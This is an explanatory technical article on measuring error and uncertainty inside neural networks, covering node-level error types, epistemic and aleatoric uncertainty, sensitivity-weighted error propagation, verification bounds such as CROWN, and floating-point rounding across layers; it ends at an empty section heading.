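# Measuring Error and Uncertainty Inside Large Neural Networks

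## What an error at an internal node can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units in layers. Each unit, or node, computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it, and the numbers in the last layer give the output, such as a label for a photograph or a guess at the next word of a sentence. Uncertainty quantification, a field shared by statistics and machine learning, provides methods for estimating margins of error on these outputs. Engineers also estimate error in the numbers between input and output when they compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, and researchers do so when they study a model's internals to work out what it computes. They often use the same word, "error", for largely unrelated quantities.

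### From an input to an answer

A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two internal nodes and two outputs. Its weights are numbers that training has fixed. Let the inputs be 1.0 and 2.0. The first node multiplies them by its weights, 0.5 and 0.8, and adds a constant of 0.2, its bias:

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.3

A nonlinear function then acts on the sum. Without this step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The simplest common nonlinear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the node's activation is 2.3. The second node has weights −1.0 and 0.3 and a bias of 0.1. Its sum is −0.3, so its activation is 0.

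The output layer computes another weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. This raw score is called a logit. The first node's output weights are 0.8 for answer A and 0.2 for answer B, so A gets a logit of 1.84 and B gets 0.46. The second node is at zero and adds nothing. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, which gives A about 0.80 and B about 0.20. The difference between the two logits, 1.38, is the logit margin.

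The networks behind current chatbots are transformers, and they do the same kind of arithmetic on longer lists of numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. That vector is the token's first hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as

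$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state. The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other tokens, and *h′* is the hidden state after that addition. The MLP is a small network like the one above. It maps the vector to a larger number of nodes, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Because each layer adds to what it receives, the last hidden state is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. A final set of weights turns the last hidden state into one logit per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

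DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download its weights), shows how many internal values a large model computes. It has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are used to compute any one token (DeepSeek, 2026). Each of its 61 layers takes a vector of 7,168 numbers as input, which makes 437,248 numbers per token, and the residual stream is four times as wide as that vector. The MLP in each layer is divided into blocks called experts. One expert always runs, and a router picks six of the other 384 for each token. Each expert has 3,072 internal nodes, so a token passes through 21,504 of them per layer and 1,311,744 in the whole model. A thousand-token answer produces about 1.3 billion node values, not counting those in attention.

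*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes a larger model, Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights and 93 layers. Its layers are no wider, at 7,168, but *GC-MoE K3* (2026) lists 16 routed and two shared experts per token, again with 3,072 nodes each, so each token uses 55,296 expert nodes in a layer.

### No right value for a hidden node

Error is measured relative to a reference. For a thermometer, the reference is the true temperature, and for an opinion poll, it is the whole electorate. For a network's output, it is the right answer included with each training or test example. The examples include no right answers for internal nodes, and training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs without setting targets for the values in between.

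In the small network, the gap is more than a missing column in the data, because the first node's activation of 2.3 cannot be right or wrong in itself. Doubling the node's incoming weights and bias changes its activation to 4.6, and halving its outgoing weights then restores both logits, for this input and every other. No test of the two networks' answers could favour either activation.

The same problem affects features, the larger patterns that researchers look for inside networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so a claim about one needs a reference for the claimed property. Anyone who wants a margin of error at a node therefore has to choose a reference first, and five are in common use.

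### Five margins for one value

Take the node at 2.3 again. Some of the figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is real.

*Rounding error* is the distance between the value the hardware produced and the value exact arithmetic would give with the same weights and input. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, cannot represent 2.3 exactly. Its nearest number is 2.296875, so storing 2.3 introduces an error of about 0.003. The exact value is an unusually well-defined reference, but it still needs to be stated because it depends on which weights are used. DeepSeek stores the weights of its routed experts in a four-bit format, and comparing a node with exact arithmetic on those weights gives a different error than comparing it with exact arithmetic on the finer weights they were rounded from.

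*Input variation* is the spread of the node's value when the input varies. If the second input comes from a sensor whose readings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight of 0.8 scales that to 0.4. For a chatbot, the variation might be a set of paraphrases of one question, and the measured spread depends on which paraphrases are chosen.

With *weight uncertainty*, the input is fixed and the weights vary. Training on a finite set of examples does not fully determine the weights, so another run or another sample of data would have produced different ones. If a weight of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.05, an input of 2.0 produces a standard deviation of 0.1 at the node.

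*Distance from normal* compares the value with those the node usually takes. Suppose that over ten thousand ordinary inputs the node averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A value of 2.3 is then 1.8, or three standard deviations, above the average. That is unusual but not necessarily an error, because a good input on a rare subject could also produce it.

*Reconstruction error* is the difference between a network's activations and an interpretation tool's approximation of them. A sparse autoencoder, for example, approximates activations as a sum of a few readable directions. If the tool's version of the node is 1.6, it has missed 0.7, and any account of the network based on the tool leaves that part out.

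So one activation has five margins (0.003, 0.4, 0.1, 1.8 and 0.7), and none can replace another. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic reduces the rounding error but not the sensor noise. A better autoencoder reduces the 0.7 but doesn't make the value more typical. Using a different set of ordinary inputs would change the 1.8 even if the network stayed the same.

Most people care more about whether the final answer is right, and the reference for that is the true answer. The small network favours A with a probability of 0.80. If the truth is B, the network is wrong even with exact arithmetic, a noiseless sensor and the node at its everyday value. Conversely, a large margin of error at an internal node can be harmless, because A's logit is 1.38 above B's and that gap can shrink a good deal before B overtakes A. Calibration is whether answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time, and checking it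 takes many answers.

The questions also differ in the access they require. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts published methods for language models into white-box and black-box. All the Bayesian and ensemble methods it lists, which mostly address uncertainty about weights, are white-box. Most of the methods that compare several sampled answers need only the text. The white-box category also includes methods that use only the probabilities of the output tokens, which some commercial services supply. The table separates these access requirements more finely.

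| Question | Reference | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding error: how far is the value from exact arithmetic? | The same calculation at much higher precision | Weights and activations |
| Input variation: how much does it vary with the input? | The node's values over a stated spread of inputs | Activations; weights as well, for a formula instead of sampling |
| Weight uncertainty: how much would it vary under other plausible weights? | The node's values under weights that also fit the training data | Weights, and usually training data or several trained copies |
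| Distance from normal: how unusual is it? | The node's values on a chosen set of normal inputs | Activations |
| Reconstruction error: how much does an interpretation tool miss? | The original activation | Activations; control of the running model, to test whether the missing part matters |
| Is the final answer right? | The true answer | Outputs only |

A customer who sees only a closed model's text output can therefore check its answers and see how they change under rewording, but cannot determine any of the five margins for an internal node.

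### Noise and lack of knowledge

Statisticians have an older way of dividing uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and on the textbook account no amount of further data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. Noise in the input looks aleatoric and weight uncertainty looks epistemic, and a much-used formula splits the uncertainty of an output *y* accordingly, with θ for the weights:

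$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y \mid \theta)] + I(y;\theta)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. A fifty-fifty prediction has one bit of entropy, and a prediction that gives one outcome 100% has none. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the predictions from each plausible set of weights, and it counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much those predictions disagree, and it counts as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks are equally plausible. If both give A and B 50% each, the whole bit is aleatoric. If one gives A 100% and the other gives B 100%, the average prediction is still fifty-fifty, but the whole bit is epistemic.

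Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use this second case to show that specialists do not agree on what they are measuring. Those who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models call it maximal here, while those who define it by the number of models that training has not ruled out call it close to minimal, since only two remain. Specialists also disagree about aleatoric uncertainty. If a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data is added. Some call that error aleatoric because it is irreducible for straight lines, but others do not, because a curve would remove it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise makes the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depend on the chosen class of models.

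Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, goes further and proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual definition as the reducible kind. In his example, a fair coin has been flipped and the result is hidden. Every training example belongs to type 0, where the labels are unrelated coin flips. The model must predict the label for type 1, which is the hidden result. The formula classifies all the uncertainty about that label as epistemic, since knowing the result would remove it. Yet a billion more examples of type 0 would not reduce it, while a single example of type 1 would eliminate it. Young concludes that "reducible" has no meaning until one says which data one could collect. The example is extreme, because type 1 never occurs in training. If it occurs at a small rate η, the uncertainty does fall, but only after about 1/η examples,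 which is a large number when the inputs are rare.

Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by measuring the disagreement among several separately trained networks. Young shows that in one training regime this disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic term stays positive, and that in another the disagreement reflects the scale of the random starting weights. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The two estimates therefore put inputs in nearly the same order and are interchangeable for most purposes, although this counts against the estimators more than against the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

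Language adds cases that fit neither heading. Asked to name a desert animal, a model may spread its probability over a dozen correct answers, which is neither noise nor ignorance. Uncertainty about an ambiguous question can look irreducible even though asking what the user meant would resolve it. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. They ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models, and every method did worse when the uncertainty had a source other than missing knowledge. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of answers by quality and 0 is a random one, asking the model to state its own confidence scored 0.611 on questions with one right answer and 0.262 on those with several.

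*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to using two words for many concepts, which seems right. The two words still work as shorthand in a well-defined task. But another person can check an "epistemic uncertainty of 0.3 bits" only if they know the class of models, the set of plausible weights and the data one might still collect.

### Why one neuron is often the wrong unit

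The single node, which has been the unit of measurement so far, is the wrong unit for some purposes. A few neurons come close to standing for one concept each, as early researchers hoped all would, but many respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report the same of attention heads in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and they find whole layers too coarse a unit.

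The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has nodes by giving each feature a direction across many nodes. For example, three features can share two nodes if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first node then responds to all three features. Each feature is read by projecting the pair of activations onto its direction. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. When the first two features are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Shi and colleagues call this effect "interference", and it does little harm as long as features seldom occur together.

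A neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition, because this also happens when features have orthogonal directions that do not line up with individual neurons. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis that has not been rigorously proven, and they cite features that do not lie along straight directions.

The meaning of an error at a single node depends on the node's location and the kind of error. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each node separately, so a single node is at least a meaningful part of the computation. In the residual stream, the transformer's basic equations don't distinguish a node's axis from any other direction. Rounding is an exception, because hardware rounds each stored number separately. For other margins of error, the error along a feature's direction often matters more, and it combines the errors of many nodes.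 For a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), errors of 0.4 and −0.3 at its two nodes cancel exactly, while errors of 0.4 and 0.3 shift the feature by 0.48.

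## Why the errors of single nodes cannot be added up

The sum of the errors measured at every node has little connection with the error in a network's answer, so it can't serve as a margin of error for the whole network. The sum is easy to compute, even for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it means adding about 1.3 million numbers per token. But it doesn't account for whether the errors reinforce or cancel each other, and it depends on arbitrary units. It also counts some errors many times and includes others that never reach the output.

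### Errors that move together

Treat the errors of *n* nodes as random quantities *e*₁ to *e*ₙ with standard deviations σ₁ to σₙ. The variance of their sum is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big) = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

The covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If every node's error has the same standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the right-hand side becomes *n*σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

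If 1,000 nodes each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors are independent, the sum of the errors has a standard deviation of 3.2. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum is 10.5, and if every pair has a correlation of 1, it is 100. Adding the 1,000 standard deviations also gives 100, so simple addition is correct only when all the errors are perfectly correlated.

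The middle case causes the most trouble in practice. A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to see in a plot, and telling it from zero with reasonable confidence takes about 40,000 samples. Yet the covariances of the 499,500 pairs of nodes together contribute ten times as much variance as the nodes do individually. Small correlations are also hard to avoid, because the nodes in a layer receive the same inputs. In the small network with two internal nodes, noise in the second input changes both.

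Errors can also cancel. Suppose two nodes are each 0.1 too high. If they enter the output with weights of 1 and −1, the output doesn't change, but if both weights are 1, the output is 0.2 too high. The node errors are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the node errors can give the correct output error for both. Errors can cancel in softmax too, because adding a constant to every score leaves its result unchanged, as Ataei (2026) points out in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. An error that raises both logits of the small network by 5 therefore leaves the probability of A at 0.80.

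### Arbitrary units

Doubling the first node's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights left the small network's answers unchanged. Multiplying and dividing by any other positive factor *c* also works, because ReLU(*cz*) equals *c* times ReLU(*z*). With a factor of 10, sensor noise that moved the node by 0.4 moves it by 4.0 but still moves A's logit by 0.32. An engineer could give the same network any total error above zero, summed across its hidden nodes, by choosing such a factor for each one.

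*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most recent language models have replaced ReLU with SwiGLU. A SwiGLU node computes two weighted sums, passes the first through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the second. The node's output can still be rescaled in the same way, because the factor of 10 can go into the weights of the second sum.

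Dividing each node's error by the node's usual spread removes the units, since multiplying a node's values by ten multiplies both its error and its spread by ten. But the sum then weights a node that determines the network's answer the same as one that barely affects it.

### Inherited and erased errors

Each layer of a transformer adds to the hidden state it receives, so an error in a token's starting vector persists to the last layer unless something removes it. Suppose the error is 0.1 and every layer passes it on unchanged. Adding up the errors measured at the input of each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers gives 6.1, because this counts the same error 61 times.

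Adding only local errors avoids this double counting. A node's local error is the difference between its value and the value it should have computed from the inputs it received. A node that does exact arithmetic on a wrong input has a local error of zero. Another option is to add total errors, but only within a single layer.

Other errors disappear before they reach the output. The second node of the small network has a sum of −0.3, which ReLU replaces with zero, so an error that raises the sum by less than 0.3 has no effect. A layer can also erase errors from earlier layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects ways of writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights. In one construction, an MLP outputs the exact negative of what the residual stream holds, plus a new value. Adding this output to the stream cancels the old content, along with any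 error in it. The construction shows that such weights are possible, but not how often training produces them.

Normalisation rescales errors. RMSNorm, a common form in recent language models, divides a vector by its length and multiplies each entry by a fixed weight. Without the weights, it turns (3, 4), a vector of length 5, into (0.6, 0.8). An error of (0.3, 0.4) only makes the vector longer, so RMSNorm removes it. An error of (−0.4, 0.3) has the same size, 0.5, but is perpendicular to the vector, and RMSNorm shrinks it to about 0.1. If the vector had length 50, the same error would shrink to about 0.01. For a similar reason, the worst-case rounding bound that Budzinskiy and colleagues derive for a whole transformer depends on how fast the residual stream grows, as well as on the size of the weights.

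### Weighting each error by its sensitivity

A better formula multiplies each error by its effect on the output. Let *m* be the logit margin and let *a*₁ to *a*ₙ be the node values. For small errors, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\delta m \approx \sum_i J_i\, e_i, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

*J*ᵢ is the node's sensitivity, the change in the margin per unit of change at that node after it passes through all later layers. The list of these derivatives is the Jacobian. The errors have to be local, meaning that they exclude error inherited from earlier nodes. Suppose one node feeds a second with weight *w*, and the second feeds the output with weight *u*. If their local errors are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the second node's total error is *we*₁ + *e*₂, and the output's error is *uwe*₁ + *ue*₂. The first node's sensitivity, *uw*, already includes its effect through the second node, so using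 the second node's total error in place of *e*₂ would count *uwe*₁ twice.

The variance follows from the formula for a sum:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\delta m) \approx \sum_i J_i^2\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} J_i J_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

Two perfectly correlated errors with sensitivities of 1 and −1 now give a variance of zero. Making a ReLU node ten times larger divides its sensitivity by ten, so the result doesn't depend on the units. A node that ReLU has set to zero has no sensitivity to small errors in its sum.

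In the small network, the first node's sensitivity is its weight into A minus its weight into B, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 at the node therefore has a standard deviation of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 at the margin. The margin is 1.38, or 5.75 standard deviations, so this noise should almost never change the answer.

In a large network, a single backward pass, which is also used in training, gives the sensitivity of one margin to every node. The covariances are far too numerous to estimate one by one, because 1.3 million nodes have about 860 billion pairs. But an engineer can find the variance of one margin without the full table of covariances. The engineer computes the weighted sum of the errors for each of a few thousand samples, then takes the variance of those sums, which already includes the effect of correlations between the errors.

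Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, tested this kind of weighting on rounding errors in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. They simulated low-precision arithmetic for the products that feed the softmax in attention, then recomputed 0.9% of them in 32-bit precision. When they chose the products by sensitivity, the model's predictions came as close to those of a full 32-bit run as if every product had three more bits. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen products had no effect. Choosing the products most prone to rounding error didn't help either, which is fairly direct evidence against ranking nodes by their own errors. The study compared predictions only with those of the 32-bit model, not with correct answers.

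The first-order formula fails when errors are large. The small network's probability for A changes by about 0.16 per unit of logit margin. For a margin error of −0.1, the formula predicts a drop of 0.016, and the true drop is 0.017. For an error of −6, it predicts an impossible probability of −0.16, while the true probability is 0.01.

The formula can also fail for small errors when a node is close to switching on or off. If a node's sum is −0.05 and an error adds 0.2, the formula predicts no change, but the node switches on and its value rises by 0.15. In the small network, sensor noise gives the second node's sum a standard deviation of 0.15 around −0.3. If the noise is normally distributed, about 2.3% of readings switch the node on, and the figure of 0.24 does not account for them. In a model with experts, a tiny error in the router's scores can swap the sixth-ranked expert for the seventh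 and change the output abruptly, and the swap cannot be predicted from the sensitivities.

One way to check is to insert the errors, run the network, and repeat with errors half as large. If the change in the output doesn't roughly halve, the errors are outside the range where the formula works.

### Worst-case bounds

Engineers sometimes need a limit that no error in a stated range can exceed, not just a typical error. The simplest limits use Lipschitz constants. A function has a Lipschitz constant of *L* if its output never moves more than *L* times as far as its input. When functions are applied in sequence, their constants multiply, so 100 layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

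That bound can be much too high, because it is reached only when each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layers stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but the two together leave every input unchanged and so have a constant of 1.

If layer *i* introduces an error of size εᵢ, the later layers can stretch it by at most the product of their constants:

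$$\text{total error} \le \sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j$$

When every constant is 1, this is the sum of the errors, so adding them up is valid, but only as an upper limit. For 100 layers with an error of 0.01 each, that limit is 1. If the constants are 1.1 instead, it rises to about 1,378.

*BlockCert* (2025) applies a theorem of this type to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. The paper could not prove that all the blocks have a constant of 1, so it assumes a Lipschitz property and uses errors measured on test prompts. It does not claim a guarantee that holds for all inputs. Training can lower the constants, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues from earlier experiments that this reduces accuracy and that the resulting guarantees are still too weak to justify the loss.

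Interval bounds give each node a lower and an upper limit. If each input has a radius *r* around its central value, a weighted sum has a radius of Σ|*w*|*r*. In the small network, let each input vary by up to 0.1. The first node then has a radius of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.13. The second node's sum has the same radius, so it stays below zero. The logit margin lies between 1.30 and 1.46, so the network provably answers A for every input in the range.

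The method works less well in wide networks. Take layers of 4,096 nodes with random weights of variance 2/*n*, where *n* is the width. This is a common choice for starting to train ReLU networks. The average size of such a weight is √(2/*n*) × √(2/π), so each matrix multiplies the radius by

$$n\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 72$$

ReLU then roughly halves the interval's width, because a wide interval from −*R* to *R* becomes one from 0 to *R*. The net growth in width is about 36-fold per layer.

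The typical size of independent random errors, by contrast, stays about the same, because the matrix doubles their variance and ReLU halves it again by switching off half of the nodes. In a deep network, a Lipschitz bound lies between the two. Such a matrix can stretch a vector by at most about 2.83 times. The table starts with an error of 0.001 in each of the 4,096 inputs.

| Layers | Typical error at a node | Lipschitz bound for any node | Average interval radius |
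|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.4 | 47 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2,100 | 3.8 trillion |

For a single sum in the first layer, the interval is exact, because the error can reach the limit if each input error has the same sign as its weight. But the next node has different weights and would need different signs, so the same input cannot bring both nodes to their limits. Interval arithmetic allows every node to be at its worst at the same time, and the overestimate compounds with each layer. The weights here are random, though, and engineers can train networks to keep the intervals narrow. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of severe overestimates but says such methods often work well in practice.

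Methods that give tighter bounds keep track of how nodes vary together. If two nodes both equal *x*, and *x* lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts their difference between −2 and 2, although it is always zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes, which avoid this problem by writing each node as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Subtracting one node from the other cancels the unknowns and gives zero. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly, but nonlinear steps require an approximation and an extra term to cover its error.

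CROWN, a widely used method, places each nonlinear function between two straight lines and combines the lines into upper and lower limits on the network's output. Suppose a node's sum *z* lies between −1 and 3. ReLU then stays on or below the line 0.75(*z* + 1) and on or above the line *z*. At *z* = 0 the upper line is 0.75 above the true value of 0, and such gaps accumulate over the nodes that could be either on or off. A verifier can remove a gap with branch and bound, which treats *z* below zero and *z* above zero as separate cases, but thirty such nodes can produce more than a billion combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that tools for large networks usually rely on proof methods that sometimes fail to settle the question.

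Attention makes the bounds looser still. Ataei proves that methods which bound one operation at a time add up the separate maxima of certain error terms, whereas the true worst case is the maximum of their sum. For example, when *x* is between 0 and 1, *x* and 1 − *x* each have a maximum of 1, so adding the maxima gives 2, but their sum is always 1. His method bounds the terms jointly, and its bounds on the attention heads of GPT-2 small were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's.

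Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how quickly loose bounds make proofs fail as the allowed input changes grow. They trained small attention models to tell handwritten zeros from ones and tried to prove that small pixel changes could not alter the answer. With changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, CROWN succeeded on 73.8% of the images that the model classified correctly. At 0.03 it succeeded on 20.3%, and at 0.05 on 0.2%. Their method computes the exact worst case of the softmax step from the intervals of the attention scores, and raised these shares to 91.6%, 77.8% and 26.0%. They prove that no method using only the score intervals can improve on this step, so further progress needs information that the intervals leave out, such as the correlations between scores.

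### How large a network verification can handle

Neural network verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set, or finding a counterexample. Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound, and it also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

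The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Its 18 cases range from changes to a single pixel, which leave few nodes undecided, to changes to the whole image.

Another benchmark uses two vision transformers, with 68,000 and 76,000 weights. Because transformers are hard to verify, the designers limited these models to two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler kind. They also left out the images that a basic CROWN-style method could verify. Kimi K3 has about 37 million times as many weights as the larger model.

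The number of weights is only a rough guide to how hard the proofs are. One of the 2026 benchmarks rewrites a network into one that gives the same output for every input but has more undecided nodes. This makes the proofs harder, so the bounds depend on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes.

Networks can be trained to make proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. For another 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers specifically for tight bounds. One classified 83.5% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the answer. For a classifier trained for changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 5% of the proof attempts reached the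 time limit of 1,000 seconds.

So far, researchers have proved guarantees only for parts of language models. Ataei's limits apply to single attention heads of GPT-2 small, for variation in the vectors that each head reads. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees for individual attention queries in the first two of that model's 12 layers and in the second layer of GPT-2 medium. In its tests, CROWN did better than plain intervals on small models but worse on GPT-2, so rankings from small networks may not hold for larger ones. The language benchmark in VNN-COMP verifies only a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 nodes. The proof does not cover the step in which a language model turns each sentence into a vector for this classifier.

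Text also has no natural equivalent of slightly changing every pixel in an image. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens, far too many to test one by one. A proof about a whole language model would need a set of prompts structured enough to analyze together, such as prompts that fit a fixed pattern.

Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run on hardware that rounds. This affects the competition because a counterexample very close to a decision boundary may hold in one program and fail in another that adds the same numbers in a different order. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the required output by up to 0.0001, but did not use them to reject another tool's proof.

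## Measuring rounding error layer by layer

Rounding error has an exact reference value, so an engineer can measure it at every node by repeating the calculation in higher precision and subtracting one result from the other. It is harder to tell whether an error of a given size changes the network's output.

### Number formats

A floating-point number is a binary form of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. With *m* mantissa bits, a format divides the range between one power of two and the next into 2ᵐ equal steps, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Rounding to the nearest number causes a relative error of at most 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾. Many authors call this limit machine epsilon, but others use the name for the gap just above 1, which is twice as large.

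| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Machine epsilon | Largest number | 2.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000006 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.29999995 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.0005 | 65,504 | 2.30078 |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | 0.004 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.296875 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 0.06 | 448 | 2.25 |

FP16 and BF16 take the same amount of memory. FP16 has finer steps than BF16 but overflows above 65,504, while BF16 has the range of FP32.

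Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Just above 256, BF16 numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives a value halfway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A program that starts at zero and adds 1 a thousand times in BF16 never gets past 256. Hardware often avoids such losses by multiplying 16-bit numbers and keeping the running total in FP32, but the order still affects the last digits. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors and then adds the partial sums in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests it is handling.

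### Comparing two runs

The measurement compares two runs of the same network. The reference run converts the stored weights to FP32 and does all its arithmetic in FP32, while the other run uses the network's usual format. FP32 also has rounding error, but its epsilon is 65,536 times smaller than that of BF16, and a 64-bit run can check it. Both runs must process the same tokens, because if each generated its own text, they would stop doing the same calculation as soon as one token differed.

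At each layer the engineer records the reference hidden state *h* and the everyday one, *ĥ*. The length of *ĥ* − *h* divided by the length of *h* is the relative error. This total includes error from earlier layers. Let *f* be a layer in high precision and *f̂* the same layer in the everyday format. Then

$$\hat h_\ell - h_\ell = \big[\hat f_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1})\big] + \big[f_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big]$$

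The left bracket is the layer's local error, and the right bracket is the inherited error after the layer has stretched or shrunk it. Separating them requires running each high-precision layer one extra time, on the everyday hidden state.

The last step compares the error with the logit margin. Let *z* be the reference logits, Δ*z* their errors and *a* the leading token. The everyday run picks a different token exactly when, for some other token *b*,

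$$\Delta z(b) - \Delta z(a) > z(a) - z(b)$$

In the small network from the first section, storing the first node's value in FP8 changes it from 2.3 to 2.25. The node's sensitivity is 0.6, so the margin falls by 0.03, from 1.38 to 1.35, and the answer is still A. If the margin had been 0.02, the same error would have changed the answer to B.

### What theory says about growth

Budzinskiy and colleagues analyze numerical stability by bounding how much new error each part of a transformer introduces and how much it magnifies error already in its input. They allow separate precisions for the inputs to matrix products, the running totals, the nonlinear functions and the residual stream. They prove that RMSNorm computes an accurate result for any input. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's average, and when one entry is far larger than the rest, LayerNorm's error depends on the size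 of the remaining entries. Programs usually subtract a constant from all the softmax scores to prevent overflow, and the paper shows that this at most quadruples the sensitivity to errors.

The bound for a whole transformer depends on both the size of the weights and the growth of the residual stream. Each attention and MLP part ends with a matrix whose output the network adds to the stream. Halving all these matrices halves both what the layers add and the rounding error in it. If the stream shrinks in proportion, the relative error stays the same. Tests on GPT-2 confirmed this, except where the rescaling changed how the stream grew. Smaller weights alone therefore don't make a transformer more accurate in relative terms.

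The analysis excludes mixture-of-experts models and its bounds are worst-case, so finding the typical rounding error requires measurement.

### BF16 against FP16

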